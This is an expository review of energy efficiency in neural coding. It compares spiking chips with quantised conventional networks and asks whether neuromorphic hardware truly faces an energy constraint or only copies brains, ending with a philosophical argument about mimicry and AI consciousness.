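The model matches the mice on both energy and tuning, but Hung and colleagues chose the ratio of two constants so that a 29% cut in energy would broaden tuning by 32%. If the constant they added to the energy term were zero, the same cut would broaden tuning by 41%. A model with a fixed firing rate can therefore describe the data, but it did not predict them. The researchers plan a stronger test, checking the model's predictions for how resting potential and membrane leak change together in neurons with different firing rates.

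The claim that energy regulates how precisely neurons respond has strong support in male mice, where long-term food shortage lowered ATP use and leptin restored precision. The claim is less certain in females and untested in most other parts of the mammalian brain. These experiments provide no evidence that a food shortage makes cortical neurons fire less or makes their code sparser.

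## How spiking chips save energy, and when they do not

A digital spiking chip uses electricity to do arithmetic, fetch weights from memory, update its neurons' stored states and route spike messages. It also loses some to leakage, the current that transistors let through even when idle. Sparse firing reduces arithmetic, weight fetching and routing, but hardly changes state updates and does not reduce leakage.

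| Use of energy | When the chip uses it | Effect of halving the number of spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | One addition per spike per connection | Falls by about half |
| Fetching weights | Once per spike per connection, unless the chip keeps weights at hand | Falls by up to half |
| Updating neuron state | Every neuron, at every time step | Hardly changes |
| Routing messages | Whenever a spike leaves its core | Falls by about half |
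| Leakage | Whenever the power is on | Does not change |

### Where the electricity goes

Many spiking chips, including Intel's Loihi, consist of small cores joined by a network. Each core keeps the weights and membrane potentials of its own neurons in local memory. In *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) model the energy use of this layout. They estimate that one addition uses about 0.05 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) in a 22-nanometre manufacturing process.

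A spiking chip saves energy mainly by skipping work for silent neurons. Adding a weight also takes less energy than multiplying by it, as advocates of these chips often stress, but this contributes little to the saving. *All in One Timestep* (Castagnetti, Pegatoquet and Miramond, 2025) cites an estimate that arithmetic at synapses takes only about 1% of the energy in a spiking version of VGG16, a well-known image-recognition network. Moving weights and potentials in and out of memory takes far more.

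If a neuron fires in three time steps, a spiking chip may have to fetch that neuron's weights three times, whereas a chip running a conventional network typically fetches them once. A spiking chip can avoid the repeated fetches by keeping the weights close to its arithmetic circuits between time steps, though not every design allows this.

A spiking chip uses energy on a neuron even when no spike arrives, because the neuron's potential still leaks and the chip has to calculate how far it falls. Yan and colleagues count the energy of one read and one write of each neuron's potential at every time step, whether or not the neuron fires. A chip could postpone the leak calculation until the next spike arrives, but it would still have to store the potential in the meantime.

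Routing is harder for a chip than for a brain in one respect. Each neuron in a brain has its own axon, so a spike's route identifies its sender. On a chip, many neurons share the same links, so each message has to carry an address. Distinguishing 4,096 senders takes 12 bits, while the spike itself is one bit. Yan and colleagues estimate that moving one spike to a neighbouring core takes 3 pJ with this overhead. If the chip instead sends a continuous stream with one slot per neuron, the slot identifies the sender, and each bit takes 0.25 pJ.

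Leakage is the closest counterpart to the energy a neuron uses to maintain its resting potential. Yan and colleagues leave it out, but it can matter a great deal for a chip that is idle most of the time. *Neuromorphic Parameter Estimation for Power Converter Health Monitoring Using Spiking Neural Networks* (Baik, Poursiami and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a spiking network could check the condition of a power converter using 3.3 microjoules per check. The paper's average power of 3.3 microwatts, at one check per second, assumes that the chip uses no energy between checks. If the chip leaked just 10 microwatts, leakage would use about three times as much energy as the checks.

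Measurements on current chips would settle many of these questions, but most available comparisons rely on calculation. The 3 pJ routing figure comes from the first Loihi chip. *The Sparsity Ceiling* (Wang, 2026) estimates energy from published figures for single operations, and notes that replacing the estimate with a measurement would require data from newer chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 or SpiNNaker2.

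### Keeping messages short

A message between cores travels over a grid of links, and each link it crosses is called a hop. The shortest route takes as many hops as the rows plus columns separating the two cores. To keep routes short, mapping software tries to put neurons that exchange many spikes in the same core or neighbouring ones.

Yan and colleagues cite an average of 1.5 hops for one mapping method on a five-by-five grid. Messages between randomly chosen cores would average 3.2 hops, so good placement roughly halves the distance. They cite an average of 0.64 hops for VGG16, which means many spikes never leave their core, and 4.75 for models like the Transformer, the design behind most large language models.

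Placing neurons on a chip so that their messages travel shorter distances is a form of wiring economy, and the problem resembles the one that Kaiser and Hilgetag's algorithm solved by swapping the positions of brain areas. However, a shorter axon also has less membrane to maintain, whereas a chip's links are fixed, so better placement reduces the energy for each message but not the upkeep of the links.

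### Matching a spiking network with a conventional one

Many claims for spiking networks are based on comparisons with conventional networks that use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. This is a weak baseline, because engineers can often round those numbers to a few bits with little loss of accuracy, producing a quantised network. Yan and colleagues compare each spiking network with a quantised network that has the same connections, the same weight precision and about the same ability to represent information.

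They begin with a neuron that signals by the number of times it fires. Over *T* time steps it can send any count from 0 to *T*, which makes *T* + 1 levels. A conventional neuron can represent the same levels with this many bits, where the brackets mean rounding up:

bits = ⌈log₂(*T* + 1)⌉

In 5 time steps a neuron can fire 0 to 5 spikes, which gives 6 levels and takes 3 bits to represent. Fifteen time steps give 16 levels, which take only 4 bits. A spiking neuron matches its non-spiking twin exactly if it has no leak, subtracts the threshold after each spike and never receives more input in one step than its threshold. Real networks come close. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a spiking VGG16 with 5 time steps scored 91.8% and its non-spiking twin scored 92.2%.

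Counting spikes uses time steps inefficiently. Five steps could in principle carry 32 different patterns of spikes and silences, but a code that only counts spikes distinguishes just 6 values, from zero to five. The quantised twin avoids this waste because each of its bits has a different place value.

### The 5.7% threshold

Yan and colleagues find that, with five time steps (*T* = 5), the spiking network uses less energy than its non-spiking twin only if its spike rate is below about 5.7%. This threshold applies to neurons with 4,096 inputs and 4-bit weights, messages that travel one hop, and a twin in which 80% of activations are zero.

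The non-spiking twin uses the least energy when it sends all its activations, including the zeros, in a continuous stream. Moving the 3 bits from one input takes 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 pJ, and fetching a weight adds about 0.13 pJ, for a total of about 0.9 pJ per input. The weight-fetching figure is derived from the spike rate at which a continuous stream becomes the better choice for the spiking network too.

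In the spiking network, each spike takes 3 pJ to move, 0.13 pJ for the weight and 0.05 pJ for the addition, or about 3.2 pJ. An input has five opportunities to fire, so the two networks use equal energy at a spike rate of:

0.9 ÷ (5 × 3.2) ≈ 5.6%

The full model, which also includes reading and writing the membrane potentials, gives 5.7%.

The range of usable spike rates below that threshold is narrow. If a fifth of the twin's activations are nonzero, the matching inputs in the spiking network must each fire at least once in five steps, which requires a spike rate of at least 4%. At 5.7%, they can fire an average of 1.4 times each. The spiking network therefore uses less energy than its twin only if most of its active neurons spike just once, in which case the number of spikes conveys little more than whether a neuron was active.

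Yan and colleagues also trained networks and put their actual spike rates into the model, adjusting hop counts and weight reuse for each type of network.

| Network and task | Time steps | Spike rate | Energy relative to the quantised twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 7.1% | 1.41 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 8.5% | 1.97 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 5.9% | 1.07 |
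| RepVGG, ImageNet photographs | 10 | 12.4% | 2.23 |
| Transformer, judging whether sentences are positive | 3 | 34% | 1.50 |
| Transformer, same task | 15 | 30% | 3.76 |

The spiking Transformers fire so often that addressing each spike separately uses more energy than sending a continuous stream of bits. In a continuous stream, a spiking network sends one bit per neuron at each time step, or *T* bits over *T* steps, while its non-spiking twin sends only about log₂ *T* bits per neuron. With 15 steps, the spiking network sends 15 bits instead of 4, a ratio of 3.75. The calculated energy ratio for a spiking version of the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 was almost the same, at 3.79.

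### Why data movement decides the result

Yan and colleagues raised and lowered each energy figure by 50% to find out which assumptions matter. The threshold ranged from 3.4% to 10.8% when they changed the energy for moving data, and from 5.4% to 6.1% when they changed the energy for fetching weights. Changing the energy for arithmetic moved it by at most 0.05 percentage points.

They then varied how much more energy a bit takes in a spike message than in a continuous stream, using 12 versions of VGG16.

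| Energy per bit in a spike message, relative to a continuous stream | Versions in which the spiking network uses less energy |
|---|---|
| Equal | 12 of 12 |
| 4 times | 11 of 12 |
| 12 times (the usual assumption) | 1 of 12 |
| 64 times | 0 of 12 |

Whether spikes save energy depends on the links that carry them and how far they travel. With 4 time steps, a spike rate of 10% and no reuse of weights, the spiking network saves energy only if messages travel fewer than 0.46 hops on average. If the chip keeps weights between time steps, the limit rises to 0.67 hops.

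The threshold of 5.7% does not apply to every spiking chip, because it depends on a routing figure from an older chip. The formulas also count routing energy at every input of every receiving neuron, even though one message can serve many neurons in the same core. Sharing messages would reduce routing energy in both networks, so its effect on the threshold depends on the chip. Omitting leakage and the control circuits that schedule spikes makes the threshold more uncertain. Yan and colleagues note that omitting the control circuits may slightly favour the spiking network.

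The result also applies mainly to codes that count spikes. Each active neuron can instead fire once and convey a value through the timing of that spike. When Yan and colleagues recalculated the VGG16 results this way, the spiking network used less energy than the non-spiking one in five of six versions on CIFAR-10 and two of six on the harder CIFAR-100. They used existing activations and did not retrain the networks, so the calculation shows a possible energy saving but not whether the networks would stay accurate.

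Coding images by spike timing may reduce accuracy. *STEP* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of converting images into spikes for three spiking Transformers. Repeating the full image at every time step gave about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but using the time of the first spike gave only 82% to 84%. These tests changed the coding of the input, and a network designed around spike timing might do better.

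Castagnetti and colleagues let a neuron send a small whole number instead of a 1. One such message may replace several one-bit spikes, so the chip sends one address instead of several. They estimate that this cuts energy use, including the energy for memory, by a factor of two to three. Sending numbers also makes the network more like a conventional quantised one, since its neurons no longer send all-or-none signals.

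### How far firing can fall

Spiking chips save energy only at very low firing rates, so their networks need to stay accurate while firing rarely. Wang trained spiking networks with a penalty for firing above or below a target rate. A penalty on activity alone had silenced the network trained on images, leaving it at 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing.

The image network classified small pictures of clothing. The penalty cut the firing rates of its hidden layers, which lie between input and output, from 16% and 27% to 5% each. This did not reduce accuracy, as the sparse network scored 76.6% and the unpenalised spiking network 74.7%. Both scored well below a conventional network with the same architecture, which reached 88.1%.

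Wang estimates that the sparse spiking network used about a fifth of the conventional network's energy. The whole difference comes from the energy assigned to each operation, 0.9 pJ for an addition and 4.6 pJ for a multiplication with addition, a ratio of 5.1. The two networks performed almost exactly the same number of operations, because the spiking network replayed each picture over 10 time steps and its input layer accounted for 61% of its operations however little the hidden layers fired. The estimate leaves out memory and routing. If arithmetic takes only about 1% of a spiking network's energy, as in the estimate that Castagnetti and colleagues cite, a fivefold saving on arithmetic is little guide to the total.

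A camera that reports only changes in brightness could save much of the energy used for input, because its signal is already sparse. Wang did not test one. Even without the input layer, a rate of 5% may be too high for 10 time steps, because the energy figures behind the 5.7% threshold would put the break-even rate at about 4%.

The language task gave two very different results. The models predicted text one character at a time and were scored in bits per character, where lower is better.

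| Model | Firing rate | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional recurrent network | n/a | 2.62 |
| Spiking recurrent network | 63% | 3.45 |
| Spiking recurrent network, target 10% | 50% | 3.48 |
| Conventional Transformer | n/a | 3.05 |
| Spiking Transformer | 27% | 3.55 |
| Spiking Transformer, target 2% | 2% | 3.57 |

A recurrent network reads text in order and has to keep all its memory of the text in the current state of its neurons. The penalty could not reduce its firing below about 50%. A Transformer stores a record of each earlier character and reads those records when needed, so its spiking neurons do not have to hold the memory. Its firing fell to 2%, but the records grow with the length of the text and need more memory than small chips have.

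The Transformer result needs some caution because the model had only one layer and predicted text less well than the recurrent network. Its score barely changed when its neurons fired 14 times less often, which could mean that the neurons encoded information efficiently or that the model's predictions depended little on them. Silencing the neurons would help tell these apart, but Wang reports no such test.

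### The entropy bound

Wang explains the recurrent network's high firing with a limit on how much a sparse state can store. Suppose a network has *n* neurons, and a fraction *p* of them fire at each step, where *p* is below one half. The number of patterns with at most *pn* active neurons is no more than 2 to the power *n* × *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) is the same binary entropy that gives the most energy-efficient firing rate for a neuron. If the network has to keep *M* possible memories apart, it needs at least *M* patterns, so:

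*n* × *H*(*p*) ≥ log₂ *M*

Suppose the network must remember a sequence of eight symbols from an alphabet of 16. There are 16⁸ possible sequences, so storing one takes 32 bits. With 128 neurons, each has to carry an average of 0.25 bits, and at least 4.2% of them must fire. With 512 neurons, the minimum falls to 0.7%. Adding neurons lets the network fire more sparsely, but a chip then has more potentials to store and more circuits that leak current.

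Tests on artificial tasks support the direction of these effects. When a network had to copy a sequence, the lowest firing rate that still worked rose from about 4% for four symbols to 8% for eight. With firing held at 5%, a network with 128 neurons scored 48% on eight symbols and one with 512 scored 77%. The minimum firing rate also rose in a classification task that required no memory, from 9.5% for 10 categories to 26% for 160.

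The sizes fit less well, because distinguishing 160 categories takes only 7.3 bits. For a layer of 128 neurons, the lower bound would therefore be below 1%, far less than 26%. The bound may be correct but still explain little of what a trained network does. The following figures, calculated from the formula, show how demanding a lower bound of 50% would be.

| Information needed, as a share of one bit per neuron | Lowest possible firing rate |
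|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 100% | 50% |

The bound would force the recurrent language model to a 50% firing rate only if every neuron had to carry a full bit at every step. Wang does not estimate how many bits the model's memory needed. The network may have used nearly all its capacity, or the training method may have missed a sparser solution. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this kind of network is hard to make sparse, but weaker evidence that it cannot be done.

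### Memory and idealised estimates

Even when spikes save energy on arithmetic, storing the potentials can use up the saving. Shen and colleagues calculated the energy use, in millijoules, of three versions of an image-processing Transformer with 30 million parameters.

| Version | Computing | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, full precision | 41.77 | 1.39 | 43.16 |
| Conventional, quantised | 16.34 | 0.17 | 16.51 |
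| Spiking | 11.57 | 5.59 | 17.16 |

The spiking network uses 60% less energy than the full-precision network but 4% more than the quantised one. It has to store a 32-bit potential for each neuron at each time step, while the quantised network stores each activation once, in only a few bits. The memory figures are consistent with 4 time steps and 4-bit activations, which would mean 128 bits per neuron for the spiking network and 4 for the quantised one.

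A difference of 4% is easy to reverse. If the chip stored potentials in 8 bits, the energy for memory would fall to about 1.4 millijoules and the total to about 13, although Shen and colleagues do not test whether accuracy would hold. They also assume that every bit comes from a 16-megabyte cache and takes 3.12 picojoules.

The energy used to access neurons' stored potentials matters much less in Yan and colleagues' model, because each core keeps the potentials in a small memory nearby and each update covers thousands of inputs. Reducing the number of inputs from 4,096 to 64 lowers the break-even spike rate only from 5.7% to 5.4%. A chip with local memory can therefore avoid most of the problem in the Transformer calculation. It still has to route spikes and fetch weights, both of which that calculation leaves out.

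Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) report much larger savings in *SpikingBrain*. They converted an existing language model into spiking versions with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. Adding spikes and 8-bit weights lowered the models' average score by about 2%. Each activation becomes a whole number, which a chip can send as a short series of positive or negative spikes. In the smaller model, about 69% of the slots in these series are empty.

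Pan and colleagues estimate that the spiking model uses 97.7% less energy than 16-bit arithmetic and 85.2% less than 8-bit arithmetic. These percentages cover only arithmetic. An activation produces an average of 1.13 spikes, and each spike needs one 8-bit addition at 0.03 pJ, so each activation uses about 0.034 pJ, compared with 1.5 pJ for 16-bit arithmetic and 0.23 pJ for 8-bit.

They also report that 18.4% of the model's channels produce no spikes at all, so a chip could skip fetching their weights. This saving in weight fetching is proportionally far smaller than the reported saving in arithmetic. Routing spikes between cores could be a larger problem still. If each spike took 3 pJ to reach the next core, as in Yan and colleagues' model, moving 1.13 spikes would use about 100 times as much energy as adding their weights, unless many neurons shared each message.

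Pan and colleagues describe their hardware assumptions as idealised, and they ran the models on ordinary graphics processors, which cannot take full advantage of sparse spikes. The models are much faster on long texts, by more than 100 times in one estimate, but this speedup comes from a different way of processing earlier text, not from spikes.

General-purpose processors can also benefit from sparse firing. In *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions*, Scheffler (2026) added a circuit that fetches data from a list of scattered addresses to a group of general-purpose cores. For a spiking network, the list identifies the neurons that fired, so the cores fetch only the weights they need. On a spiking image network, the circuit raised the share of time the arithmetic units spent on useful work from 9.3% to 52% and made the cores 3.3 times as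 energy-efficient.

In simulation, these cores were 2.2 to 4.4 times as energy-efficient as LSMCore, a specialised neuromorphic processor, with the higher figure for 8-bit numbers. The added circuit also speeds up work unrelated to spikes, such as weather-style grid calculations. The saving depends on skipping zeros, which a processor can do without imitating neurons in any other way.

### A brain's spike and a chip's operation in joules

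Lennie estimates that a spike in human cortex uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, including its effects on receiving neurons. Breaking down one ATP molecule in a living cell releases about 8.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so the spike uses about 200 picojoules (pJ). It triggers transmitter release at 8,750 synapses, half of those it reaches, so the energy per releasing synapse is about 23 femtojoules (fJ), or 0.023 pJ.

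Baik and colleagues cite a figure of 9.9 pJ for each synaptic operation on a chip, which is what the chip does when one spike arrives at one connection. Another group measured this figure on a processor made in a 40-nanometre process. On these figures, the chip uses about 430 times as much energy per operation as the brain.

The ratio depends heavily on what the brain's figure includes. Lennie's estimate for a spike leaves out resting potentials and housekeeping, which together use most of the cortex's energy. Dividing the cortex's total energy use among its successful synaptic events, at Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second, gives about 180 fJ per event.

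| What the figure covers | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|
| Human spike, Lennie's estimate | 23 fJ |
| Human spike, with the lower sodium entry ratio measured in mammals | 17 fJ |
| All energy use in human cortex | about 180 fJ |
| One addition alone on a 22-nanometre chip, Yan and colleagues | 54 fJ |
| Synaptic operation on a 40-nanometre chip | 9,900 fJ |

When all of the cortex's energy is included, the chip uses about 55 times as much energy as the cortex, rather than 430 times. Cells also lose roughly half of the energy in glucose as heat before it reaches ATP, so counting the energy in glucose instead would roughly halve that ratio. None of the brain figures includes the long axons that connect distant areas through the white matter.

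Multiplying the chip's energy per operation by the number of operations leaves out the energy used by the sensor that supplies the signal and by the chip while it waits. The per-operation figure also comes from a single processor made with an older manufacturing process. A newer chip should use less energy, but in the 22-nanometre estimate, the addition alone uses more than twice as much as a synaptic event in Lennie's estimate for a spike.

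Synapses in the cortex are unreliable, whereas a digital chip adds the same stored weight every time a spike arrives. Some of the chip's extra energy therefore goes toward precision and reliability, which a network may not need.

The energy a task uses depends on the number of operations as well as the energy per operation. Baik and colleagues' spiking network fired at a rate of only 7.1%, but it ran for 100 time steps and so needed 333,470 synaptic operations, compared with 58,752 multiply-add operations for the conventional network. Baik and colleagues still estimate a 270-fold saving because they assume the conventional network runs on a general-purpose microcontroller that uses about 15,000 pJ per operation. If both networks used 9.9 pJ per operation, the conventional one would need 0.58 microjoules per check, less than a fifth of the spiking network's 3.3.

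## Whether a chip faces the constraint or only shows its result

A response to an energy constraint is a feature that a system has because energy was scarce or hard to obtain. A low firing rate can be such a response. If a chip fires sparsely, the constraint may have shaped the chip's own design, or only the brains its designers copied. The firing looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowing how the code arose.

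### Constraint without response, and response without constraint

A system can face an energy constraint without responding to it. For example, a battery-powered camera might run a conventional network in which most neurons are active. The battery limits how long the camera can work, but the network encodes images the same way it would on mains power.

A response to a constraint can also outlast the constraint or appear without it. A cactus in a well-watered greenhouse still grows a thick, water-storing stem because its ancestors evolved where water was scarce. A researcher can train a simulated network to fire rarely even when the computer running it has ample electricity.

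One test of whether a code is a response to an energy constraint is whether it would have developed differently with unlimited energy. The answer depends on how the code arose.

| Route to a sparse code | What was scarce or costly at the time | If energy had been free |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection on animals | Food, and so ATP | The code would probably use more spikes |
| Engineers cutting a chip's power use | Electricity, battery life or cooling | The designers would have had less reason to use spikes |
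| A penalty in training on an ordinary processor | Nothing | The code would be the same |
| Copying a finding about brains | Nothing, unless the designers also wanted to save power | The code would probably be the same |

Animals whose neurons fire more than necessary have to find more food, and may leave fewer offspring when food is short. Engineers face a milder version of this problem. Boahen (2019), a designer of neuromorphic chips, estimates the energy for an operation by multiplying the number of active neurons by the number of connections each has. In a network of 1,000 neurons with 100 connections each, that product is 50,000 if half the neurons are active and 5,000 if 5% are. Boahen presents spikes as one way to keep the number of active neurons small.

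Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a score called the loss, and a researcher can add a penalty to the loss that grows with the network's activity. Wang used such a penalty to bring firing rates down to 5%. The penalty only adds to the score, so the processor's electricity supply makes no difference.

Designers can copy features of the brain without considering energy, though they often do consider it. When Pan and colleagues converted a language model into a spiking one, they made each neuron's threshold depend on its membrane potential to keep the neuron from being silent or overactive. The adaptable thresholds of real neurons inspired this design. They hope future chips will use the model's sparse spikes to reduce power use.

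### What chip designers said they were doing

Designers of real chips say they aim both to cut power and to copy the brain. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Carver Mead, who named the field, argued that the cost of computing, including the equipment needed to supply energy and remove heat, had always followed the energy used. Mead (2022) repeated the point in almost the same words.

Mead estimated that the brain was a billion times as energy-efficient per operation as the digital technology of 1990. That was probably too high, because Lennie's later figures imply that a synaptic event uses more than 200 times the energy Mead assumed. But the estimate explains why Mead wanted to "reverse engineer" the nervous system and use it "as a guide" to chips that needed less power. Mead estimated that an artificial retina built this way used about a ten-thousandth as much energy per operation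 as a digital design.

Energy was one reason to copy the brain, and its abilities were another. *Implementing Neural Architectures Using Analog VLSI Circuits* (Maher, DeWeerth and colleagues, 1989), which Mead co-wrote, begins by pointing out that biological systems routinely recognise speech and judge visual motion, tasks that were beyond the most powerful computers of the time.

IBM's TrueNorth chip, released in 2014 with a million artificial neurons, was built for a similar mixture of reasons. Dharmendra Modha, who led the project, wrote that the team concentrated on minimising the product of power, area and delay. Power multiplied by delay is energy, so this means minimising energy times area. He also wrote that the design was inspired by the hypothesis that the cortex consists of many copies of one small circuit. The team's announcement, *Breaking News* (2014), describes the goal as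 building a "brain-inspired machine" and says that DARPA, the American defence research agency that ran the programme, set the target of a million neurons.

So the constraint did act on these chips, through designers who wanted to use less power and copied the brain because it seemed to have solved that problem already. But a chip's design does not determine how often the neurons running on it fire. That depends mainly on the network, which may come from a different group with different aims. If someone runs Wang's penalised network on a low-power chip, the penalty set in training shaped the neural code, even though engineers designed the hardware to save electricity.

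### The case for convergence

Perhaps it matters little whether a chip's designer copied sparse coding from the brain. Any device that sends signals has to distinguish them from noise, make up for leakage and connect its parts with wires. If these constraints lead all such devices to the same design, the chip's sparse code is a response to the same problem the brain faces.

Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, argues in this way from electronics to the brain, proposing that the most efficient computation mixes analogue and digital signals and spreads information over many wires, each with just enough signal to stand out from the noise. Since the brain runs on about 12 watts, Sarpeshkar concludes that it probably works like this too. Sarpeshkar's earlier thesis, *Efficient precise computation with noisy components* (1997), makes a similar inference about hearing. Building an electronic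 version of the cochlea, the inner ear's sound-sensing organ, suggested why the real one senses sound with a travelling wave instead of a set of separate filters.

Mead gives an argument about wires that applies to any material. Imagine a flat sheet covered with neurons, each with an area *A* to itself. Every wire has the same width *W*, and *p*(*L*) describes how many wires of length *L* each neuron has. For the wires to fit,

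∫ *W* · *L* · *p*(*L*) d*L* = *A*

where the lengths run from 1 unit to the full width of the sheet. If the number of wires falls with the square of their length, the area each neuron needs grows only with the logarithm of the sheet's width. Widening the sheet from 100 to 1,000 units then adds 50% to that area. If the number of wires fell only in proportion to their length, the area would grow tenfold, and a large brain would be almost entirely wire. The same rule holds in three dimensions.

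This is good evidence that brains and chips have to keep most of their wires short. But the argument is about space, so it would hold even if energy were unlimited.

The formula for the most energy-efficient firing rate, *x* + *x*^*r* = 1, applies equally to ATP and electricity because its only parameter is *r*, the energy of a spike relative to silence. But *r* differs between devices, and so does the most efficient code. If a chip sends one bit per neuron in a continuous stream, a 1 and a 0 use about the same energy, so *r* is close to 1 and the most efficient code has about half the neurons active. If the chip sends a separate message for each spike, *r* can be much larger, and sparse firing saves energy.

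### Why a machine might not converge

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, accepts that energy tightly constrains biology but argues that an artificial system built from scratch need not work like a brain. Brains are made of cells with a particular metabolism, must grow from the inside, and evolved to solve the problems of a particular environment. A computer can sort a thousand items in microseconds, while a person would need about an hour, because the computer handles the list directly instead of through billions of neural firings.

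Sandberg also estimates the minimum power that physics requires for a brain's activity. If each spike discards about one bit of information, that minimum is less than a billionth of a watt, while the brain uses roughly 20 watts. Physical law therefore allows a very wide range of designs. Any convergence must come from practical constraints such as wiring and leakage, which depend on what a device is made of.

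Sandberg discussed how much energy AI might need, but not whether it would use a sparse code. Some conventional language models have a kind of sparseness. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router selects a few blocks of the network, called experts, for each piece of text and leaves the others idle. Pan and colleagues use this method in their larger model. Judging by its name, about 12 billion of its 76 billion parameters are active at a time. They say the method adds capacity with little extra computing.

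Engineers who wanted to reduce computation arrived at sparse activity, but in large blocks that don't need spikes. The case for convergence with the brain therefore seems fairly strong for the general principle of leaving unneeded parts idle, but much weaker for the brain's particular code.

### A network trained to minimise "energy"

In software, researchers can impose a cost on a network and see what develops. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, showed a network of 784 artificial neurons a series of handwritten digits in counting order, with 0 following 9. Each neuron received the brightness of one pixel plus feedback from the other neurons:

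total input = pixel brightness + feedback

The network had no task. Training only reduced the average absolute value of the sum of pixel brightness and feedback, which Ali and colleagues used as a proxy for the energy used by spikes and synaptic transmission. The network couldn't dim the pixels, so it had to produce feedback that cancelled them. For example, if a pixel's brightness is 0.8 and the feedback is −0.7, the sum is 0.1.

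After training, the network inhibited the pixels of whichever digit was due next, with increasing accuracy as the series went on. This resembles predictive coding, a theory that the brain suppresses the input it expects and passes on mainly what is surprising. About 17 neurons carried predictions, while more than 500 signalled errors. When Ali and colleagues silenced the prediction neurons, the network's predictions stopped improving over the series. Silencing the same number of other neurons had little effect.

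Ali and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the total input is almost the same as predicting it, so it isn't surprising that the network learned to predict. The network's division into prediction and error neurons is more interesting because nothing in the penalty specified it.

Another of their results weakens the link between energy and prediction. They also trained networks with one penalty on the neurons' output and another on the size of the weights. These networks could use about as little "energy" as the original, but they saved it through broad inhibition that was not aimed at the next digit. Even in this simple setting, whether saving energy produced predictive coding depended on which quantity the researchers penalised.

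In *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025) later applied the same kind of penalty to a network that received patches of natural scenes and signals about eye movements. The network learned to cancel the input it would receive after the eyes moved. In *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025) extended the approach to spiking neurons.

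Energy was not scarce in Ali and colleagues' experiment. At each step, an ordinary processor did about 615,000 multiplications, one for each weight in a 784-by-784 grid, whether the network's "energy" score was high or low. The score could therefore fall a long way without reducing the electricity used.

Engineers had already built a similar feature into hardware by copying biology. In Mead's account, the artificial retina uses the average brightness around each point as a prediction of that point's brightness and passes on only the difference. A circuit that subtracts a prediction from its input could therefore come from evolution, a training penalty or an engineer who had studied the eye.

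### A network trained to keep its connections short

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) penalised long connections instead of activity. According to the University of Cambridge, they gave each node of an artificial network a position in a virtual space and made it harder to build connections between distant nodes. As the network learned a simplified maze task, it developed hubs, highly connected nodes that pass information across the network. Individual nodes also came to respond to a mixture of features, such as several locations in the maze, as neurons in complex brains do.

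Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, tested how much of this kind of structure depends on space. In their networks, training reduces

total loss = task error + γ × constraint

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the baseline version, the constraint is the sum of the sizes of all the weights, which favours few and weak connections wherever they are. In the spatial version, each weight counts in proportion to the distance between its two neurons and to a measure of how easily signals can travel between them by any route. The 100 neurons sit on a grid of 5 by 5 by 4. If neighbours are one unit apart, opposite corners are 6.4 units apart, so distance alone makes a connection between corners 6.4 times as costly as an equally strong one between neighbours.

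Both versions became more modular as they learned, meaning their neurons formed groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Some of the modularity therefore came from a general preference for few connections. The spatial penalty added to it, making the spatial networks more modular than the baseline and concentrating their weight in fewer connections. Sheeran and colleagues found this in both conventional and spiking networks, although the spiking ones only had to exceed 45% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 5%.

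Real positions in the brain seem to matter too. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports that networks predicted people's measured brain activity only when they were spatially embedded, with brain regions in their true positions. In *Paying the Price for Reach* (2025), stronger penalties gave sparser, shorter and more modular wiring, and the best setting depended on network size. But researchers choose the strength of the penalty and can search for the setting that makes a network most brain-like, whereas an animal's body and food supply determine the penalty on its wiring.

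The distances in these models are a table of numbers. A connection between "distant" neurons uses no more memory or electricity than one between neighbours. Like the experiment by Ali and colleagues, these models show that a penalty can produce brain-like features when nothing is scarce. They also give some support to the idea that natural selection shaped brains in this way, because they show that such a penalty could be enough, though they can't show that it was the actual cause.

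Achterberg expects that robots will need a brain structure similar to ours if they have to process a stream of new information on limited electricity. These experiments did not test whether a real shortage of power would make robots converge on such a structure.

### The mimicry argument

A chip's resemblance to a brain may also be a poor guide to what lies behind it. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, explain when a resemblance should not count as evidence. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

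1. When one thing mimics another, the resemblance is not normally enough to show that the mimic has the underlying feature that the resemblance suggests.
2. An important range of AI systems mimic the outward signs of consciousness.
3. For those systems, we therefore cannot infer consciousness from signs that would indicate it in a human.

The first premise depends on what Schwitzgebel and Pober mean by mimicry, which involves a model, a mimic and a receiver. The model has an observable trait that normally goes with some underlying feature, and the receiver treats the trait as a sign of that feature. The mimic has a similar trait because of how the receiver reacts to it. For example, viceroy butterflies look like toxic monarch butterflies because predators avoid anything that looks like a monarch. This explains the viceroy's wings whether or not the viceroy is toxic, so the wings are not good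 evidence that it is.

For the second premise, Schwitzgebel and Pober point to large language models. The first stage of training rewards a model for matching human text, and people then read its output as meaningful. Different training text would have led to different output, even if the world had been the same. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that later training, which can reward correct answers and successful actions, makes a model less of a pure mimic.

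The conclusion is limited. It doesn't say that mimics lack consciousness, only that showing they have it would take some other argument.

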